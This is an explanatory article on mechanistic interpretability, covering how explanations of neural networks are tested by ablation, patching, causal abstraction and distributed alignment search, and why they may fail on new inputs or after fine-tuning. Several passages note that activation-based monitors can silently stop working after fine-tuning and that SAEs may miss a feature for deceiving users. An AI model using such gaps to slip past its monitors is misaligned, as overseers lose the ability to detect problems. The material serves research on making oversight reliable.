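# How far explanations of neural networks can be trusted on new inputs and after model updates

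## What does a simplified explanation of a neural network claim?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are good. Its makers therefore have a working system but no explanation of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that explanation by examining the network's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the field's name to the researcher Chris Olah. Researchers usually compare the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

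An explanation of a neural network is an abstraction, a human-readable description of part of the network's workings that leaves out most of the detail. Anyone who has the weights can use a computer to list every multiplication and addition, but Millière and Buckner (2024) remark in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that such a list would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context. A developer may want a shorter description to predict how a model will behave on a request nobody has tried, to repair a fault, or to monitor a running system for signs of trouble. Each of these uses applies the description to inputs that were not in the experiments that produced it, and often to other versions of the model.

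### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. One of them, GPT-2 small, is tiny by today's standards (124 million weights), and researchers still use it as a convenient test case. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies this task in detail. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

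The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. The lists then pass through twelve layers. Each layer computes an update from the current lists and adds it to them. The numbers at any intermediate point are called activations, and they change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

A layer has two sorts of part. Attention heads, twelve to a layer in GPT-2 small, move information from earlier positions in the sentence to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole step as

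$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the running set of lists after layer $\ell$, known as the residual stream, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) After the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token it could produce next. For the running example the number to watch is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 across sentences of this type.

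Because each part of the network adds its own contribution to a common stream, a researcher can single out one attention head and ask what difference its contribution made.

### Concepts as directions

The simplest abstraction matches a concept to a direction in the activations. A list of 768 numbers is a point in 768-dimensional space, and a direction $\phi$ is a fixed pattern in that space. The claim is that the projection $\phi^\top h$, a single number, measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$. For the sentence about the drink, one direction might represent "the name that occurs once is Mary" and another "the name that occurs once came first". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, constructed such directions from labelled sentences. Sums of these directions approximated the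 model's activations well enough to replace them on this task.

Researchers usually look for a direction with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sufficiently sensitive instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond does anything with the word.

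*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for the property in the world that it stands for. Here, "feature" means a direction or unit in the network's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers change an activation and see what happens to the output.

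Ablation removes a component's contribution. A crude method is to set its output to zero, but later parts of the network may depend on the usual level of that output, so zeroing it can also disrupt them. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average keeps what those sentences have in common and removes the information about which name occurs twice.

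Patching copies in an activation from another run. Suppose the model has also processed "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". A researcher saves the output of one head from that run, processes the Mary sentence again, and puts the saved numbers in place of the head's own. If the output shifts from "Mary" towards "Anna", the head was carrying information about which name to produce. Barez and colleagues define the effect of replacing the activations of a set of components $S$ as

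$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the ordinary run on input $x$, the second term is the run with the replacement values $\tilde h_S$, and $M$ is a measure of performance such as the logit difference. The same formula covers ablation when the replacement values are averages or zeros.

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that produce a behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. Directions found this way can make chat models refuse more or fewer requests. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may act through several features at once or through an unintended mechanism, so successful steering is evidence that the vector influences the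 behaviour but does not explain how.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. There is also reason to suspect that networks represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, with the directions overlapping slightly, a conjecture known as the superposition hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the whole stock of features without labels. It is a second, separate network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them. In the version that Makelov and colleagues use,

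$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

over a large stock of activations. The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second punishes the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The decoder's columns must have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every strength, stretch the columns to compensate, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. One widely used SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for its 768 numbers. People, or other language models, then label each feature by reading the passages on which it is most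 active.

On the Mary and John task, SAE features can have convincing labels but little effect on the model's answers. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on activations from the end of such sentences and found features for individual names, which were far more active when the name was the right answer than when it was the repeated one. Removing a feature lowered the logit difference by 0.7, against an average of 3.73 in that experiment. With fifteen of these features removed together, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. The fifteen accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full SAE. This is a small study of one task, but Makelov and colleagues had already found that SAE features on this task made sense to a reader but were worse than hand-labelled directions for controlling the model. SAE features did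 compare well with principal component analysis, a standard statistical decomposition, in another model, Pythia-410M. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that patching a few SAE features there changed the output more effectively than patching principal components.

So the explanation "this feature stands for Mary as the answer" may describe fairly well when the feature is active but still be a poor guide to how the model arrives at "Mary".

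### Circuits and algorithms

A circuit is meant to describe the route. It consists of the network components that researchers believe perform a particular task, and the connections between them. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the running example has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Its main steps are as follows.

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads look back to the first "John" and add a signal that this name has occurred before.
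2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pick up that signal and turn the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads, also at the end, therefore settle on "Mary" and copy it to the output.

With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output, the model kept 87% of its usual logit difference. That is a strong result, but the explanation omits important parts of the model. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running and did not explain them, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are missing. Surprisingly, ablating all the name mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added these backup heads to the circuit, but they would have missed them if they had looked only for heads that matter when the model runs normally.

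An explanation that leaves out the heads as well is a short algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. This is the simplest of the four kinds of abstraction and in one respect the broadest claim, since it applies to any sentence with names in it, including sentences nobody has run through the network. But it doesn't show where in the network to intervene. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another, addresses how the steps of such an algorithm relate to the parts of a network.

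A direction, a set of SAE features, a circuit and an algorithm can all describe the same network without contradicting each other. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, a description is good or bad for a particular purpose, and it matters a great deal whether people use it under conditions similar to those of the experiment.

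### New inputs, fine-tuning and new models

Every result so far comes from one set of weights and one collection of sentences. Either can change.

An explanation can fail on new inputs even when the network has not changed, because the sentences the researchers studied never exercised some part of the network. A gap between the inputs used in development and those met in use is called distribution shift. Wang and colleagues deliberately caused such a failure by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the moment when John hands something over. Both names then occurred twice. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% normally, while an extra "John" instead of the extra "Mary" did no harm. The algorithm correctly pointed to this weakness. Taken literally, however, it removes both names and gives no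 answer, whereas the model still favoured "Mary" about three times in four. Something else in the model must have produced that preference, and the researchers say that they do not fully understand what.

Smaller changes can matter too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, varied the object that John hands over, which should be irrelevant under any of the descriptions above. GPT-2 small failed on 93% of prompts with "the keys" and on 7.5% with seven other objects. (They scored more strictly than Wang and colleagues, counting any next word other than the right name as a failure, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model chose the wrong person.) An SAE feature labeled "cryptographic keys" was strongly active on the failing prompts and almost inactive elsewhere, so it looked like the cause. But ablating it did not help; accuracy on those prompts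 went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. It changes the model's weights but leaves its components in place, so we can still ask whether a particular name mover head does its old job. A developer with a library of probes and labelled features will want to know whether to rebuild it after each update. Barez and colleagues note that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, so a tool that compares the model before and after may list an old feature as a new one. They also note that many worrying behaviours first arise in fine-tuning, which means a monitor is most likely to go out of date when its owner most needs it.

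These failures give no warning. A steering direction produces no error message when it stops working, and a monitor continues to report no problems when its feature no longer matches its concept.

When a newly trained model replaces the old one, even the locations of components no longer correspond. Training starts from random numbers, so the ninth head of the ninth layer in one model has no particular relation to the head in the same position in another. The new model may also have a different number of dimensions, in which case a direction from the old one won't fit. The type of mechanism can carry over, but only new experiments can show whether it has. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger relative, Wang and colleagues again found that a small set of heads directly drove the output on this task, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names at all.

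Some kinds of abstraction depend more on a particular model than others do. A direction or an SAE feature is a set of coordinates in one model's activations, and a circuit is a list of that model's parts. The three-step algorithm includes no coordinates or parts, so it could in principle be true of GPT-2 small, fine-tuned versions of it and a model that nobody has trained yet. But because the algorithm doesn't specify where its steps happen, someone who wants to repair or monitor a new model has to find them again in that model.

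## How is an explanation tested against the network?

Testing the three-step algorithm for the Mary and John task also requires a claim about where in the network each step takes place. Causal abstraction is a theory of when the algorithm and that claim, taken together, are true of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory in general form and uses it to restate, in common terms, most of the field's methods, including ablation, patching, SAEs and steering.

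### Two causal models and a map between them

A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each one that computes its value from the others. A neural network fits this definition because its activations are the variables and its weights determine the rules. An algorithm fits it too, with far fewer variables. Intervening on either model means replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value, then recomputing everything that depends on that variable.

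Suppose a network adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. This algorithm has five variables: the three inputs, $S$ and the output. A map, or alignment, connects the algorithm to the network. It assigns a separate group of activations to each variable and leaves out the rest. It also includes a rule for each group that translates a pattern of activations into a value. For $S$, that value is a whole number from 0 to 18.

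The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write this as

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(x)\big).$$

On the left side of the equation, the network $\mathcal{L}$ runs on input $x$ under intervention $i$, and $\tau$ translates its state into values for the algorithm's variables. On the right, $\delta$ translates the input, $\omega$ translates the intervention, and the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ runs with both. The equation must hold for every input and every intervention that the map covers. Agreement without interventions would be a weak requirement, since every correct method of adding three digits gives the same sums.

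### Swapping a value between two inputs

Most possible settings of the activations for $S$ correspond to no value of $S$, so researchers usually use only activations that the network produces on some real input. An interchange intervention copies the activations assigned to one variable from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

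If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), swapping $S$ in the algorithm changes it to 4 + 5 = 9 while $c$ stays at 3, so the output should be 12. That result is informative because neither input produces 12 on its own. If the network still outputs 6, the copied activations probably had nothing to do with the sum. If it outputs 15, they carried the whole answer, not just the sum of the first two digits.

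Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the two outputs match. For one variable and a set $D$ of base and source pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{swap}(s)}(x) = \mathcal{H}_{\mathrm{swap}(s)}(x)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the match is perfect. The task is to decide, given two pairs of shapes, whether both pairs contain identical shapes or neither does. They chose the weights of a small network by hand so that one group of four neurons records whether the shapes in the first pair are identical and another group does the same for the second. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two sources. A program confirmed the equation for all of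 them. Checking every combination is possible only for a tiny set of inputs. In a network trained on the same task, the weights also don't show which neurons to group.

### Finding where a variable is held

In a trained network, $S$ may not belong to any particular set of neurons. It may instead occupy a few directions, each of them spread across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for these directions by training. It uses a matrix $R$ with $k$ perpendicular rows of length one, which pick out a $k$-dimensional subspace of the activations, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies in that subspace:

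$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top\big(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The search starts from a random $R$. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm determines the answer the network should give after the swap (12 in the example above), and training adjusts $R$ to make that answer more probable. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in training.

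DAS can therefore find variables that swapping individual neurons would miss. But it also chooses the location by searching for whatever makes the test succeed. Restricting the search to a rotated set of coordinates partly limits this problem. Proofs show that with no restriction on the map, the test is trivial to pass.

### When the match is only partial

Real scores usually fall short of 100%. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that swaps of $S$ in the digit-adding network always match when the source has $a + b$ of at most 9, and match 60% of the time when $a + b$ is larger and there is a carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to 9 or less. With sources drawn evenly from all pairs,

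$$\mathrm{IIA} = 0.55 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0.60 = 0.82.$$

A researcher who happened to draw every source from the pairs without a carry would have reported 1.00. Both figures are correct, but 1.00 applies only to sums without a carry, and 0.82 does not show that every failure involves a carry.

The theory allows for imperfect matches through approximate abstraction. Anyone who reports a degree of match has to choose a measure of similarity between the two models' states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. For IIA, similarity is whether the outputs agree, and the statistic is the average. A stricter user could take the worst case instead, which would give the digit adder a score of 0. Geiger and colleagues want these choices left open because different uses call for different standards, and some kinds of input may need a perfectly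 faithful explanation for safety reasons. This seems right to me in theory, but in practice the distribution over interventions is often just whichever prompts were convenient to generate.

An IIA reported without its distribution is like a drug's success rate reported without the patients.

Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret a hypothesis that passes 70% of its swaps, since it could be mostly right or could misrepresent the whole computation. They propose no longer requiring one simple model to explain every input. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, then used DAS to look for possible intermediate results at each layer. The three numbers were still separate up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. In the layers between, every partial sum matched on some swaps and failed on others. The sum of the first two numbers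 did best, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second.

The hypothesis that the subspace holds the finished total had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including the early ones where no addition had taken place. The 256-dimensional subspace was large enough to carry everything about the source that affected the answer, so swapping it always produced the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it leaves the computation a black box. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that an explanation is informative.

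Their method scores each simple model on every pair of inputs. A greedy procedure then gives each model the largest set of inputs it can find on which that model reaches a chosen IIA, and leaves the remaining inputs to the trivial model. The strength of the combined explanation is the share of inputs not left to the trivial model. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, one combination covered 75% of the 64 possible inputs with an IIA of 100%, and another covered 88%. Single models covered about half or less. When the required IIA was only 80%, single models covered every input, so combining them had no advantage.

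For the imaginary digit adder, this would be a real improvement on 0.82, because the inputs without a carry would go to the model with $S$ and the rest would be acknowledged as unexplained. But the procedure chooses the inputs by their test results, so it produces a list of inputs and no rule for deciding where an untested one belongs. That matters little when there are 64 or 1,000 inputs and researchers can test them all, but it matters a great deal for ordinary language, where they can't.

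### Sufficient, necessary and backed up

A successful swap shows that the chosen activations are sufficient to change the output as predicted while the rest of the network stays as it was. It does not show that they are necessary, because other components might be able to supply the same information if those activations were missing.

Tests of circuits have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit and showed that the circuit could do most of the task, but other parts of the network might also be able to do it. Geiger and colleagues point out that an ablation test corresponds to a causal model with only an input, an output and a variable for whether the ablation took place. Because this model has no variable for the concept itself, the test can show whether the network relies on a component for some behaviour, but not what values the component represents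 or how later parts use them.

Ablation is an imperfect test of whether a component is necessary, because the rest of the network may compensate, as the backup name mover heads did. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour for whole attention layers in a study of factual recall, where ablating one layer caused another to compensate. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so gives a network an obvious reason to develop spare capacity.

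Researchers measure the compensation by comparing the head's direct effect with how far the logit of the correct next token falls when they ablate the head. The direct effect is what the head adds to that logit without going through later components. If a head contributes 1.0 directly and the logit falls by only 0.4, other components have made up 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applies this comparison to individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, other components compensated, though imperfectly.

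A small drop in performance after ablating a component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because backup components may take over its role. Ablating the component and its backups together helps, but only if researchers already suspect which components are backups.

### Pathways that the network does not normally use

Swaps can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a part of the network look important when it normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. Given a number $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

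$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third passes the number from the input to the output.

Suppose we now swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the swap did not change the third unit. The difference in the first unit between the two inputs moved the second unit away from zero, which changed the output through a path the network never uses on its own.

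The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 small. On the Mary and John task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in the layer 8 MLP that records whether the repeated name came first or second. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the circuit. Swapping along the learned direction reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the MLP's entire activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation, the swap reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. Many such directions can exist because the MLP compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, which leaves at least three quarters of the dimensions with no effect on its output.

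Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same decomposition to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they remove the part that has no direct effect on the output, only 20% of the effect remains and the swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8, so the correct explanation would fail the test. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is arbitrary in this small example, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

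The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. The swap along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a shift in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would cut the logit difference by about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

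Researchers disagree less about where the information is. In the residual stream after layer 8, Makelov and colleagues found a direction that changed the answer in 74.8% of cases, and Wu and colleagues found one with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70%. Wu and colleagues also found the information spread more widely over the attention heads than the circuit diagram suggests. In that diagram, heads 6 and 10 of layer 8 supply the information, but together they reached an IIA below 20%.

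The reply shows that the decomposition cannot be used to define a misleading direction, but the discrepancy between the effects of copying the learned direction and copying the whole MLP remains. If copying everything in a component has almost no effect, a large effect from copying one direction within it is evidence that the component could produce that effect, but poor evidence that it normally does.

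Swapping activations to test an explanation can put the network into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. They found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstructions and a variant of distributed alignment search, produce activations outside the natural range. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others may activate hidden pathways that give the expected answer for the wrong reason, or alter behaviour in ways that the test inputs do not reveal. In a model with 7 billion weights,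 an extra training penalty kept the swapped activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

How often learned directions overstate a network's own use of a location has become clearer with Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They compared DAS with copying the whole activation, which involves no training, at 18,221 locations in six small language models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. A part can exceed the whole because the remainder may push the output back. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the source and base activations and $w$ is the sensitivity of the output to each activation, the effect of swapping along a direction $d$ of length one is approximately

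$$e(d) \approx (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta),$$

while copying everything gives about $w^\top\Delta$. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, copying everything has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207.

DAS normally keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find directions of this kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed this by changing only the training target. In fourteen models, ordinary DAS at the last activation before the output typically produced 1.6 to 3 times the effect of replacing the entire input. When they trained it to match that effect instead, it typically came within 3%. Testing on new examples did not generally remove the excess, because a direction can produce the same exaggerated shift on all of them. IIA can rise as well. It was significantly higher for the learned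 direction than for the whole activation at 8,800 of the 16,489 locations.

They recommend that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction also report the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, researchers should attribute the difference to the direction's training. If copying the whole activation has no effect, they should not take the direction as evidence that the network uses that place. The comparison takes little computation, but it needs care when the hypothesis concerns only part of the answer. In the digit adder, copying the whole activation could copy $c$ as well as $S$ and give 15 instead of 12. An effect no larger than that of the whole activation also doesn't prove that a direction is the right one. In the network with three hidden units, the misleading direction has exactly the same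 effect as copying all three units.

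## Can several different explanations fit the same network?

An explanation that passes its tests deserves more trust if no other explanation would have passed them. Statisticians call a model identifiable when data can determine a unique set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity, such as reproducing all the network's outputs.

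In the Mary and John task, two rules can agree on every sentence of the usual form but make different predictions on other sentences. One rule is to remove any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The other is to output whichever name differs from the last one mentioned. Testing more sentences of the usual form can't distinguish them, but adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" does. The first rule then removes both names and has no answer, while the second still gives "Mary".

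Write $e(t)$ for what an explanation $e$ predicts in an experiment $t$, where an experiment is an input with or without an intervention. Two explanations are equivalent relative to a set of experiments $T$ when

$$e_1 \sim_T e_2 \iff e_1(t) = e_2(t) \ \text{ for every } t \in T.$$

Explanations that the experiments in $T$ cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. Adding an experiment to $T$ can split a class but never merges two. Some classes are harmless because their members differ only in notation. For example, reordering an SAE's features changes its weights but not what it computes. Other classes contain explanations that differ in substance, but someone who only wants a prediction doesn't need to know which one is correct if they all predict the same thing for the new input. However, researchers usually have only one member of the class and don't know what the others are.

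### Every explanation of a very small network

Nobody can list all the candidate explanations of GPT-2 small, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function of two binary inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". A full explanation consists of the gates and their locations in the network.

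Méloux and colleagues searched in both of the directions that researchers use in practice. In one, they started from the network, listed every circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then listed every way of reading each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all, excluding trivial variants that only swap the labels 0 and 1.

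Starting from the algorithm, they tried two of the 56 possible formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each formula. Two incompatible algorithms can both score 100% because the test checks each one only on swaps of its own variables.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest candidate did not resolve the ambiguity either, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether a completely different explanation should be rejected because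 it needs one more node.

How far this applies to language models is uncertain. When a network had to compute several logic gates at once, fewer explanations fit as gates were added, at least up to four, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has many things to compute, which may lower the number, but it is also far larger, which may raise it, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. In a somewhat bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could continue any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

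XOR has only four possible inputs, and all of these explanations give the right answer for each. But their predictions can differ when something inside the network changes. Suppose fine-tuning breaks one gate so it always outputs 0. If the network uses the first formula and loses "A and B", it will wrongly answer 1 when both inputs are 1. If it uses the second and loses "A and not B", it will wrongly answer 0 when only A is 1. Someone who picked the wrong explanation would have predicted every output correctly until the update, and would then look for the fault in the wrong place.

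### With a free enough map, any algorithm fits

Méloux and colleagues placed each variable in a set of whole neurons, which is a strict requirement. Distributed alignment search (DAS) relaxes it by rotating the activations first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the rotation gives way to any reversible function $\phi$. A swap then becomes

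$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big),$$

where "swap" copies the coordinates assigned to one variable from the source to the base. They prove that with no limit on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
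2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activations and return whatever value the algorithm would have computed. After the swap, the reverse map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost surely satisfy the second if we ignore rounding, though they acknowledge that the third can fail in some networks.

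A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the researchers tried to find one. They used a small reversible neural network as the map and trained it so that swaps would have the results the algorithm predicts. The task was a version of Mary and John, and the algorithm had one intermediate variable, for whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. In Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, the map reached an IIA of 100% even when the models' weights were still random. These models did not meet the fifth assumption because they could not do the task at all, so the map had evidently learned to do the task itself.

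The results for trained networks were less dramatic but equally problematic. On a task that compares two pairs of vectors, rotations gave a high IIA in the early layers of a small network and a much lower one in the third. This difference seemed to show where the network keeps the intermediate result, but it disappeared with the more powerful map. For one algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the map they trained, so in practice the test is slightly more informative than the theorem implies.

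Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions, such as the rotations in DAS, makes the test somewhat informative again. A rotation cannot act as a lookup table for the answers, and in the 410-million-weight model its IIA rose only as the model learned the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store information in linear subspaces, and there is evidence that they don't always. The dilemma in the title is that researchers who insist on linear maps may miss how the network holds a variable, but without that restriction they can confirm almost any explanation. Linear maps aren't entirely safe either, since they sometimes reached an IIA above the network's own accuracy on the task.

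Two checks from the same experiments seem more useful than arguing about the right degree of complexity. Running the search on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from the map. Testing on names that were not in the map's training data shows whether the map found anything general, and the powerful map failed this test, with a low IIA. Neither check would make an explanation unique, because the XOR network had 159 placements even with plain neurons, no rotation and no learned map.

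### Two dictionaries for the same activations

SAEs also raise this problem, because an SAE is itself a trained network that starts from random numbers. If the features it learns are the model's own, two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings but different random seeds should learn the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds. They paired each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a pair as a shared feature if the encoder's and the decoder's weights both produced that pairing with a cosine of at least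 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%, and with nine seeds about 35% of features still appeared in only one SAE.

Some of the missing features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with the feature it was matched to in the other SAE was only 0.10. A feature may therefore be absent from an SAE only because of the random seed. This undermines the hope that a complete list of SAE features would let a developer confirm that a model has no feature for, say, deceiving its user. It is much less of a problem for a monitor built on a feature that has already been found, because the monitor can work whether or not another SAE would have found the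 same feature.

How much SAEs disagree from seed to seed depends a good deal on their type. Those that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number $k$ of the strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero. SAEs that instead penalise the total strength of the features agree more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two types on GPT-2, with about the same number of active features. Only 0.3% of the features in the penalised SAE were unstable, compared with 9.8% in the TopK one, but the penalised SAE captured less of the variation in the activations (83% rather than 89%).

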